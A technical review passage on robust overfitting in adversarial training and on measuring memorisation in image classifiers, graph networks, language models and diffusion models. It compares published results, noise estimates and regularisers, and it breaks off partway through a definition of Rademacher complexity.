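Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured overfitting as the average robust test error over the last five epochs minus the lowest robust test error at any point in training. The table gives their results in per cent. The "per pixel" rows are for attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, and the "overall" rows are for attacks with a limit on the L2 norm of the whole change. The ± figures are standard deviations over the last five epochs.

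| Data set and limit | Average of last five epochs | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, per pixel | 45.6 ± 0.40 | 39.0 | 6.6 |
| SVHN, overall | 26.4 ± 0.27 | 25.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 51.4 ± 0.41 | 43.2 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, overall | 31.1 ± 0.46 | 28.4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel | 78.6 ± 0.39 | 71.9 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, overall | 62.5 ± 0.09 | 56.8 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, per pixel | 85.5 ± 8.87 | 62.7 | 22.8 |
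| ImageNet, overall | 94.8 ± 1.16 | 63.0 | 31.8 |

On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, the robust test error reached its minimum shortly after the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 100. It then rose for most of the remaining 100 epochs, while the robust training error kept falling. Four smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves that still turned upwards, and their lowest errors were all higher than with the sudden drop. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had released.

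On CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the checkpoint with the lowest robust error to 13.4% at the end of training. The network became much easier to attack over the same period, so someone who tracked only the standard error would have missed the problem. On ImageNet, both errors rose.

### Why one epoch is not enough

The robust error jumps from epoch to epoch, even late in training. On ImageNet with the per-pixel limit, the standard deviation over the last five epochs was almost 9 points, so the error at the final epoch alone could easily have been 75% or 95%. Averaging five independent readings divides the standard deviation by √5, for example from 0.5 points to 0.22. The real reduction is smaller because each epoch starts from the previous epoch's weights, so the readings are not fully independent. Averaging over many more epochs would steady the result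 further, but it would also include epochs from an earlier stage of training.

The lowest reading has the opposite problem, because picking the minimum favours readings that noise has pushed down. Suppose a network's true robust error stays at exactly 50% for 200 epochs, and each epoch's reading adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The lowest of the 200 readings is on average 2.75 standard deviations, or about 1.4 points, below the true error, so the best epoch appears to have an error of 48.6%. The last five epochs average about 50%, so the run shows a gap of 1.4 points without any overfitting. The bias grows slowly with the length of the run, from about 0.8 points for 10 readings to 1.1 for 50 and 1.6 for 1,000.

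We can use the same calculation to estimate roughly how much of the measured gaps noise could explain. With a standard deviation of 0.41, the bias over 200 readings is 1.1 points, a small part of the 8.2-point gap on CIFAR-10. For SVHN with the overall limit, the bias is 0.7 points of a 1.2-point gap, so that gap is weak evidence of overfitting. These estimates are probably too high, because the true error is close to its minimum for only a few epochs and most of the 200 readings could not be the lowest.

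Test error varies between epochs partly because some checkpoints are better than their neighbours, and partly because some only happen to do well on the particular images in the test set. Keeping a better checkpoint is a real gain, but taking the lowest error from the test curve counts both kinds of checkpoint as improvements.

### Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images

Rice and colleagues found the lowest errors in the table by choosing checkpoints on the test set, which a developer cannot legitimately do. To see how much this mattered, they held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for a version of ResNet-18. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 points above the 46.7% of the best checkpoint by test error.

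That difference is surprisingly small for a validation set of 1,000 images, on which an error rate near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But choosing a checkpoint depends only on the differences between checkpoints, which are all evaluated on the same images. If two checkpoints differ in correctness on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is about 1.0 point. That is precise enough to avoid the later epochs, where the error is several points higher, but not to rank neighbouring epochs, which hardly matters when they are almost equally good.

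The choice of checkpoint had also distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances standard against robust error, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which appeared to be a large improvement on ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on taking an early checkpoint. Ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3% when stopped at its best epoch, with the same architecture and attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%, close to the 51.4% of ordinary adversarial training.

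### Patience rules and smoothed curves

Running all 200 epochs wastes time when the best one comes soon after epoch 100, so developers often use a patience rule to stop early. *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (Li, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2024) tested such rules on 40 training histories from published papers, 24 of them from Rice and colleagues. With a patience of 20 epochs, the rule returned the best epoch in fewer than half of the histories, while with a patience above 80 it nearly always did. Stopping too early also lowered average validation accuracy, which was 40% with a patience of 20 and 43% with a patience of 80.

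The success of long patience is weaker evidence than it seems, because 90% of the histories were only about 200 epochs long, and a rule that waits 80 epochs or more will often run nearly to the end. Short patience probably fails because progress can stall before the learning rate drops at epoch 100, so a patience of 20 can end the run before the drop that would have produced the best checkpoint.

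Smoothing the validation loss, which should make a patience rule less sensitive to noise, did not help when Li and colleagues tried it. They used a ten-epoch moving average to decide when to stop, then returned the epoch with the lowest unsmoothed loss. At a patience of 20, average accuracy was 39%, compared with 40% without smoothing, and at a patience of 40 the rule typically stopped slightly later. A moving average lags behind the loss curve and flattens sharp dips, where the best epoch in adversarial training often lies.

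Li and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed rule with a classifier that examines the recent loss curve and decides whether the network is overfitting. They trained it on 419 hand-labelled curves from small networks. When it examined the last 20 epochs, it found the best epoch in 78% of the histories. When it examined the last 40, it matched the accuracy of a 40-epoch patience rule but stopped a median of 27 epochs after the best one instead of 40. These success rates understate how useful a rule is, because the "best" epoch is the minimum of a noisy curve and nearby epochs may be just as good.

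### Remedies compared with early stopping

Rice and colleagues also tested several remedies on the ResNet-18 variant, using CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit. The L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which pushes many of them to zero, and the L2 penalty is classical weight decay. Cutout blanks out a random square of each image. Mixup trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. The last remedy added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table gives each remedy's robust test error, in per cent, at its best setting.

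| Remedy | Average of last five epochs | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.9 (chosen checkpoint) | 46.7 | 0.2 |
| L1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 | 4.4 |
| L2 penalty | 55.2 or 51.4 | 46.4 | 8.8 or 5.0 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 | 2.8 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1 | 40.2 | 6.9 |

The L2 row has two values because the paper reports the final error inconsistently. Its main table gives a final error of 55.2% and repeats 55.2 as the gap, though the other columns imply a gap of 8.8. The appendix gives a gap of 8.8 but a final error of 51.4%, which would imply a gap of 5.0. The best penalty strength is also inconsistent, at 0.005 in a figure caption and 0.05 in the text. The conference version by Rice and colleagues still has the misprinted gap and both strengths. The paper describes L2 as the best explicit penalty, but L1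 reached 53.0%, so this is true only if the 51.4% figure for L2 is correct. With either figure, L2 without early stopping had a final error at least 4.5 points higher than early stopping.

Stronger L1 and L2 penalties nearly closed the gap between the training and test curves, but the final error was worse because the network could no longer fit the training set well. A small gap is therefore not a good result in itself.

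Noise can also produce a large gap. With mixup, the robust error was noisy but kept falling throughout training, so its 2.8-point gap is probably mostly noise. With the extra images, the error ranged over almost 10 points even after training had converged, with a standard deviation of 4.3 over the last five epochs. About eleven independent readings with that spread would produce a gap of 6.9 points. Rice and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to variance rather than overfitting.

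Combining extra images with early stopping was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping alone, with a test error of 40.2% against 46.9%. The 40.2% checkpoint was chosen by its test error, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller. Sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the gain, though, because it is only about half a point on 10,000 test images. The swings between epochs are far larger than that, so most of them must be real differences between checkpoints.

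### Weight decay and label smoothing

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared more regularisers and reported both the robust error and the robust loss, which is the cross-entropy on attacked images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with the per-pixel limit of 8, and measured the robust error with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. In the table, "stopped" means the checkpoint that did best on 500 separate test images.

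| Setting | Robust loss, last / stopped | Robust error in %, last / stopped | Robust training error in %, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.91 / 1.53 | 62.8 / 54.6 | 10.7 |
| No weight decay | 4.17 / 1.55 | 65.7 / 60.3 | 12.7 |
| Weight decay 0.005 | 2.44 / 1.43 | 59.4 / 54.3 | 23.9 |
| Weight decay 0.05 | 1.65 / 1.33 | 58.1 / 54.8 | 32.8 |
| Label smoothing 0.1 | 2.48 / 1.43 | 61.0 / 55.0 | 8.5 |
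| Label smoothing 0.3 | 2.12 / 1.46 | 61.2 / 54.0 | 8.0 |

The paper gives the baseline's weight decay as 0.005, but its tables list 0.005 as a separate run with better results. The baseline's errors fall between those of the runs with no decay and with a decay of 0.001, so its decay was probably 0.0005.

Strong weight decay reduced the late rise in both loss and error. With a decay of 0.05, the loss rose by 0.32 instead of 2.38 after the stopped checkpoint, and the error by 3.3 points instead of 8.2. Label smoothing also cut the final loss nearly in half, but the error still rose by 7.2 points at a smoothing of 0.3.

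The baseline's final loss of 3.91 is well above the 2.30 of uniform guessing, so it comes mostly from confident mistakes. Smoothing makes the network less confident in those mistakes but corrects few of them. Stutz and colleagues found that reducing robust loss had little effect on robust error when the loss was above about 2.3. They did not rescale the outputs with a fitted temperature after training, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of smoothing this would have matched.

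With label smoothing, the network fitted the attacked training images at least as closely as the baseline did, whereas with a weight decay of 0.05 it got a third of them wrong. Randomly changing labels during training also worked better than smoothing. Stutz and colleagues gave 30% of the images in each batch a random label, which on average sets almost the same target as label smoothing of 0.3. The final robust error was 56.2%, compared with 61.2% for smoothing, and the robust training error was 30.0%, compared with 8.0%. They suggest the extra randomness may explain the difference. Dropout hardly helped, with a final robust error of 61.6%.

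Early stopping removed most of these differences. Apart from the run without weight decay, the early-stopped checkpoints in the table had robust errors between 54.0% and 55.0%. With only 1,000 test images, that range is too narrow to rank the methods. Strong weight decay mainly reduced the robust error of the last checkpoint.

Stutz and colleagues attribute these results to flatness, meaning how little the robust loss rises when the weights change slightly. When they randomly changed each layer's weights by up to half the length of its weight vector, the loss rose by 1.21 for the baseline, 0.65 with label smoothing of 0.3 and 0.50 with a weight decay of 0.05. Across all the networks they trained, the correlation between this rise and the robust loss was 0.85. This does not show that flatness causes robustness, because methods that stop the network from fitting its training set might produce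 both.

### Transformers and newer convolutional networks on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, varied weight decay and label smoothing for a small vision transformer (ViT-S), which splits an image into patches and processes them with attention, and for ConvNeXt-T, a modernised convolutional network. Both networks had a few extra convolutional layers at the input. They were first trained on unaltered images, then adversarially for 50 epochs with heavy data augmentation. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent against attacks limited to 4 per pixel. The defaults were weight decay of 0.05 and label smoothing of 0.1.

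| Network | Decay 0.005 | Decay 0.05 | Decay 0.5 | Smoothing 0 | Smoothing 0.1 | Smoothing 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 44.0 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.2 | 47.5 | 27.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 47.3 |

Label smoothing changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points, or ten of the 5,000 test images. A tenfold reduction in weight decay made almost no difference, but a tenfold increase lowered robust accuracy by 7 points for the transformer and 20 for ConvNeXt. These figures compare accuracy after training rather than the gap between the best and last epochs, so they do not show whether either method would reduce a late decline. Heavy augmentation may also have left little overfitting to suppress. In the same set-up, training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% for the transformer and from 47.5% to 49.5% for ConvNeXt.

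### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that robust overfitting persists and that its size depends on attack strength. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tested per-pixel limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on CIFAR-10 and found much less overfitting at 2 than at the larger limits. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly reduce. Similarly, Stutz and colleagues found that averaging the weights over training gave a final robust error of 60.0%, only 2.8 points better than the baseline, and 53.0% when combined with early stopping.

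One possible cause is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that learning to resist attacks can take far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple mathematical models. This would explain why extra images helped most in both comparisons. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, the extra images lowered the final robust error to 48.9%, and the early-stopped checkpoint was no better.

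*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises the same cross-entropy loss that the network minimises. An attack can raise that loss without causing an error, by lowering the network's confidence in a correct answer. The paper proposes an attack that maximises the amount by which a wrong class outscores the true one, while the network still minimises cross-entropy. It reports in one place that this eliminates robust overfitting and in another that it mitigates it. If the stronger claim holds for other networks and data sets, much of the gap that Rice and colleagues measured would come from the choice of attack, and a better attack during training would reduce that gap more than any of the regularisers they tested.

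## Which training examples a network has memorised

A network that reproduces deliberately wrong training labels has memorised them, but a correct prediction on a correctly labelled example doesn't show whether the example was memorised. If the network recognises a cat in a training photo, it may have memorised that photo, or it may have been able to recognise the cat without training on it.

### The memorisation score

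Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, separated the two cases by comparing networks trained with and without the example. For a training procedure *A*, a training set *S*, and an example *i* with input *x_i* and label *y_i*, the score is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x_i*) = *y_i*] − Pr[*h′*(*x_i*) = *y_i*]

where *h* is a network that *A* produces from all of *S*, and *h′* is one that it produces from *S* without example *i*. The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights.

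A training example's memorisation score is the rate at which networks classify it correctly after training on it, minus the rate for networks that never trained on it. Suppose these rates are 95% and 15% for a photo of a cat in a sink. Its score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. An ordinary cat photo with rates of 99% and 98% scores 0.01, because networks can learn its label from the other cat photos. A photo that networks fail to fit even when they train on it also scores low. If a strong regulariser cuts the first rate for the sink photo from 95% to 20%, its score falls to 0.05, although the photo is still as hard to classify without training on it.

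Feldman also proved that the average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap in accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. The average does not show whether the network memorised a quarter of the labels outright or relied a little on each, or whether held-out accuracy is rising or falling. Researchers still dispute exactly what a single example's score measures, as a later section explains.

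### Estimating the score from random subsets

Computing the score directly is impractical. Estimating it to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs without each example, or five million runs for a data set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reused the same networks for all the examples:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
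2. Repeat this thousands of times with new random subsets. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet.
3. For each example, take the share of networks that classify it correctly among those whose subset contained it, and subtract the same share among those whose subset did not.

With 4,000 networks, each photo is in about 2,800 subsets and missing from about 1,200, which keeps the random error of its score below 0.02. However, the scores apply to networks trained on only 70% of the data. A ResNet-50 reached 72.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 70% of the training data and 75.9% with all of it. If the full training set contains two nearly identical photos of an unusual cat, the network can learn the label of each from the other, so both score near 0. But a random 70% subset that omits the first photo also omits the second in 30% of cases, so the estimated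 score of each is about 0.3.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images scored at least 0.25. Few images had high scores on MNIST, where digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang found that on CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet memorised largely the same images as ResNet-50.

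They also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one ResNet-50 on all the data, froze everything but its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. This found 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers already place an image near the rest of its labelled class, so a new last layer classifies it correctly without having trained on it. This result and Ketha and Ramaswamy's finding that the late layers of a network trained on wrong labels still separate the true classes can both hold. Their main test used new images, and a network can move a memorised training image to the wrong class without moving new images that resemble it only loosely.

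### Removing the memorised examples

Memorised examples seem to improve test accuracy. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. Random removal probably did less harm because most randomly chosen images are easy and the remaining ones can substitute for them.

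The difference of 0.8 points is small, but the high-scoring group also contains the mislabelled images, which presumably either don't help the network or harm it. However, the test does not show that storing labels helps, because an unusual photo can also teach the network features that it uses for many other photos.

In a second, more specific test, Feldman and Zhang took each pair of training and test images from the same class and estimated how much more often networks classified the test image correctly when their training subset included the training image. They kept the pairs where this influence was at least 0.15 and the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. ImageNet had 1,641 pairs, involving 2.9% of its test images.

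They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point overall drop. Almost all the benefit of these training images therefore went to a few similar test images, as expected if the network had stored the training images as individual cases.

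Some of that benefit is an artefact of how the data were collected. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photos from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of them. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were similar-looking photos from different series.

### The long-tail argument

To explain why memorisation can help, Feldman first observes that a class is a mixture of many kinds of example. Photos of birds differ in species, angle and background. A few kinds are common, and many are rare. In a training set of 50,000 images, many of the rare kinds appear exactly once.

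Suppose a training set contains only one example of some kind of image, and the network cannot infer its label from the rest of the data. If that kind makes up one in 50,000 of all images, storing the label lowers the expected error by about 1/50,000, since about that share of future images will be of the same kind. If it makes up one in 50 million, storing the label gains almost nothing. It is impossible to tell from one image which case applies, so the best policy is to store both. Some of the stored examples are then useless outliers, but leaving them out would mean losing the useful ones as well.

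The cost of not storing them has a lower bound. The expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of single examples that the network gets wrong, where

τ₁ = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)]

Here *n* is the size of the training set, *α* is the frequency of a kind, and the averages are over the possible frequencies. The ratio τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculated it for 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. With 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. In a problem with ten equally common classes, a network that guesses the labels of these examples gets nine in ten wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage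 points, to an optimal error of about 15%.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- Kinds with a frequency of around 1/*n* must together make up a substantial share of the data. If every kind is either common or extremely rare, τ₁ is negligible.
- The network must be unable to infer the label from other examples. A mislabelled photo of a common kind of cat fails this condition, and memorising it is unnecessary or even harmful.
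- The observed label must be more likely to be right than any other. As labels get noisier, the cost of not storing them shrinks.
- Storing one example must change the predictions for others of its kind. Feldman showed that this holds for nearest-neighbour rules and for linear classifiers when the kinds are sufficiently different, and expects it to hold for deep networks.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) expresses doubt that the theoretical results carry over to more typical data sets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and according to *Memorization in deep learning*, the effect seen in images also appears there. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations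 of them.

If Feldman is right, a regulariser that prevents memorisation should lower accuracy, mostly on rare kinds of example. The clearest evidence comes from differential privacy, a family of training methods that formally limits how much any one example can affect the model. Feldman cites a model that reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN with differential privacy and 92.8% without it. The random noise that such methods add may cause part of that loss. The survey of memorisation in deep learning concludes that the effect of ordinary regularisers on atypical examples in normal training is still unclear.

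### Label smoothing in graph networks

A graph network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation graph, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted Feldman's score to graph networks. They trained one network on shared nodes plus a group of candidates, and another on the same shared nodes plus a different group of the same size. Each candidate's score was the first network's result on it minus the second's, and a candidate counted as memorised if its score was above 0.5.

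The synthetic graphs have 1,490 nodes in five classes and differ in homophily, the share of links that join nodes of the same class. When homophily is low, a node's neighbours give little information about its class, and the networks memorised far more. The table shows the effect of label smoothing of 0.1, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Homophily | Memorised, no smoothing | Memorised, smoothing | Test accuracy, no smoothing | Test accuracy, smoothing |
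|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.6 | 73.6 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.0 | 56.2 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| 0.5 | 46.0 | 39.2 | 63.3 | 54.5 |
| 0.7 | 26.0 | 24.5 | 77.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |

Smoothing reduced memorisation wherever there was any, but it also lowered accuracy at the three middle levels of homophily, by almost nine percentage points at 0.5. At 0.0 the network had no useful accuracy to lose, because it did worse than the 20% expected from guessing among five classes.

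Part of the drop in memorisation may come from how the score is calculated. Jamadandi and colleagues appear to compute it from predicted probabilities, and label smoothing of 0.1 with five classes sets targets of 0.92 and 0.02. Even a perfectly memorised node would then score about 0.90 instead of 1, and some nodes just above the 0.5 threshold would fall below it. The scoring method does not explain the loss of accuracy, which fits the long-tail argument, although the experiment did not test whether the loss was concentrated in rare nodes.

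Changing the graph worked better than smoothing. Jamadandi and colleagues added links between nodes with similar features, which raised homophily slightly. Where homophily was originally 0.5, memorisation fell only to 43.2%, but test accuracy rose to 70.3%. They chose the number of links partly by test accuracy, so the true gain is probably smaller. Still, the new links gave the network a shared pattern to use instead of memorising, whereas smoothing only made the labels harder to fit.

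### Verbatim recall in language models

A language model that has memorised a passage can often reproduce it, so researchers can test for recall without retraining the model. In a common version of the test, they give the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and have it generate 32 more, choosing the most probable token each time. The passage counts as memorised if these exactly match the next 32 tokens of the original.

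This test and Feldman's score can disagree. If a software licence occurs 1,000 times in the training data, the model will reproduce it, but leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, so that copy's score is near 0. According to the survey of memorisation in deep learning, a version of Feldman's score adapted to language models was high for unconventional text, such as passages in capital letters or in several languages, and low for templated documents with many near-copies.

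Exact matching is also fragile, because one changed token is enough to fail the test. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, repeated the 32-token test on passages that earlier work had listed as memorised by the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints and training data. Between 10% and 20% of the passages failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

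A finer measure is the probability that the model produces a passage when it samples its output at random. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.61. At 0.9 per token it is only 0.005, although the most-probable-token test would still succeed. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied this measure to 14 models, using 50-token passages from 200 books. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, while smaller models usually memorised less. Some models had memorised only particular passages of a book, possibly because other documents in their training data quoted them.

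Counting near-matches reveals memorisation that exact matching misses. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), one passage's exact wording had an estimated probability of 0, while versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of 0.86. Looser matching can also count coincidences, so *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts a match only if it is close to the original and long enough that recall is by far the most plausible explanation.

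### Memorisation before the validation loss rises

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models memorise only once they overfit. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters without weight decay or dropout, mostly on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. They counted a training token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most likely next token given the preceding text, and they took overfitting to begin in the first epoch in which validation loss rose.

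Language models had memorised part of their training text before their validation loss showed overfitting, and larger models had generally memorised a larger share. Larger models also needed fewer epochs to memorise 90% of the tokens, even at the same learning rate. Overfitting, as measured by validation loss, therefore cannot fully explain memorisation.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the measure is accuracy on the training text. A model can rank many predictable tokens first without having memorised them, and larger models also predict unseen text better. Eichin and colleagues' results show how large this problem could be. After 10,000 training steps, a Pythia model with about a billion parameters ranked the right token first for more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would later memorise, and for slightly more than half that share in passages it would not. Tirumala and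 colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores the model's confidence and the duplication of text in the training set.

They also measured forgetting by training the model once on a batch of held-out text and then resuming normal training. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value for larger models. Loss on the batch kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, a pattern that classifiers also show late in training.

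Eichin and colleagues used the stricter 32-token test and also found early memorisation. They compared 64 passages that the final model could recite with 64 that it could not. The model's loss on the two groups began to diverge after 256 steps for passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, and after 1,000 steps for rarer ones. Both points fell within the first 1% of training, before the model's scores on a test of basic grammar first plateaued at around step 10,000. Tirumala and colleagues had found that larger models memorise faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues' results contradict the first finding but support the second. The two studies used different measures, so their results on speed may not be comparable.

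### How much a language model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a model can memorise in total by training it on random data, which contain no patterns to learn. If each token is drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities, encoding it takes 10 bits, and no model can use fewer on new data. A trained model that encodes its training data at 4 bits per token has therefore stored the other 6. As the training set grows, the total number of stored bits rises, then levels off at the model's capacity.

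GPT-style models had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Over a training set of a trillion tokens, that is 0.0036 bits per token, so the model can have memorised only a tiny part of its training data, although it may have memorised that part completely.

Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the low end from experiments on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method on small transformers of six widths and got 0.78 bits per parameter. In both random-data experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the architecture or the training set-up.

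Morris and colleagues found that on ordinary text, a model memorised individual passages less once the training set exceeded its capacity and it began to generalise. Training on more distinct data can therefore reduce memorisation. The survey of memorisation in deep learning reports that removing duplicates also reduces verbatim recall and improves performance on new text.

There is less evidence on regularisers. Eichin and colleagues estimated how separate parts of each training update changed the loss on memorised passages. For passages that occur often, the updates from other text and from weight decay tended to raise the loss, and repeated copies had to lower it again. Rare passages that the model still memorised faced much less of this interference. This does not show that weight decay spares rare text in general, because any rare passages it erased would not be in the memorised group.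 The updates are also reconstructions, because the public checkpoints lack the optimiser's internal state.

### Weight decay and copying in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. In training, it has to recover training images to which researchers have added noise. A classifier can fit its training data perfectly without predicting worse on new data, but a diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly could only generate copies of its training images.

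*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a reason why weight decay might prevent a diffusion model from copying its training images. When little noise remains, a network that copies must pull every input towards the nearest training image, so its output has to change steeply between one image and the next. A network that has learned the underlying distribution can be much smoother. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which limits how steep the network can be.

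The experiment used artificial data drawn from a mixture of eight bell-shaped clusters. A generated point counted as a copy if its nearest training point was at most a third as far away as the second nearest. With 3,200 training points, a network with light weight decay copied often and modelled the true distribution badly. A suitable amount of decay prevented the copying and improved the fit. With 10,000 points, there was less copying to prevent, and strong decay made the model worse.

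The same setting can therefore help or harm depending on the amount of data, at least in this artificial problem. The paper's experiment on real images removed attention heads instead of using weight decay. A diffusion transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images produced copies 73.8% of the time. Removing the 20% of heads that mattered least at low noise, then training further, lowered this only to 68.6%, with about the same image quality. Removing heads at random lowered it to 66.9% but gave worse images.

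## A random-label test of dropout, weight decay and label smoothing

Computing memorisation scores requires training thousands of networks, and measuring accuracy on mislabelled examples requires a training set with wrong labels. Becker and colleagues measure memorisation in a single training run on correct labels. They add a second output layer and train it to predict labels unrelated to the images. Random-label accuracy is the share of these labels that the added layer predicts correctly.

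### An extra output layer for arbitrary labels

The method has four steps:

1. Before training, give every training image a random label from *n* possibilities, in addition to its true class. The random label stays the same in every epoch.
2. Feed the activations of the penultimate layer into two output layers, the usual one for the classes and the added one for the random labels.
3. Train the network and its usual output layer on the true classes.
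4. Train the added layer on the random labels, but do not pass its gradient back to the rest of the network.

The network therefore trains as it would without the added layer. The added layer can learn the random labels only if the activations differ enough between individual images for one layer of weights to separate them.

Becker and colleagues trained WideResNet-16-4, a 16-layer convolutional network with four times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs without augmentation or other regularisers. They also trained ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, on ImageNet for 90 epochs with AdamW, a weight decay of 0.1 and randomly flipped images. There were 10,000 possible random labels for CIFAR-100 and 100,000 for ImageNet, so guessing would score 0.01% and 0.001%.

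The number of labels has to be large because it sets the size of the added layer. ViT-B/32 has 768 activations in its penultimate layer, so each random label gets 768 weights. With 100,000 labels, each label's weights have to pick out about 13 unrelated images, compared with about 128,000 if there were only ten labels.

By the end of training on ImageNet, the added layer recovered about 70% of the random labels, and the network classified about 93% of its training images correctly. Random-label accuracy began to rise slightly before epoch 20, about when training and test accuracy started to diverge. The WideResNet memorised more, and a large enough added layer recovered essentially all the random labels on CIFAR-100.

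Random-label accuracies are comparable only between networks with the same added layer and the same data, so the 70% is not an absolute measure of how much of ImageNet the network memorised. Giving every image its own label raised the figure, and in a test with only ten labels, adding a hidden layer to the added output layer also raised accuracy. With 1,024 labels on CIFAR-100, the added layer fitted small subsets of the data but not all 50,000 images.

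### The link to Rademacher complexity

Becker and colleagues base their measure on Rademacher complexity, which Zhang and colleagues also used to interpret their random-label experiments. For a family *H* of models, *m* training inputs *x_i* and labels *σ_i* drawn as +1 or −1 by coin flips, it is

complexity(*H*) = E_σ [ max over *h* in *H* of (1/*m*) · Σ_*i* *σ_i h*(*x_i*) ]

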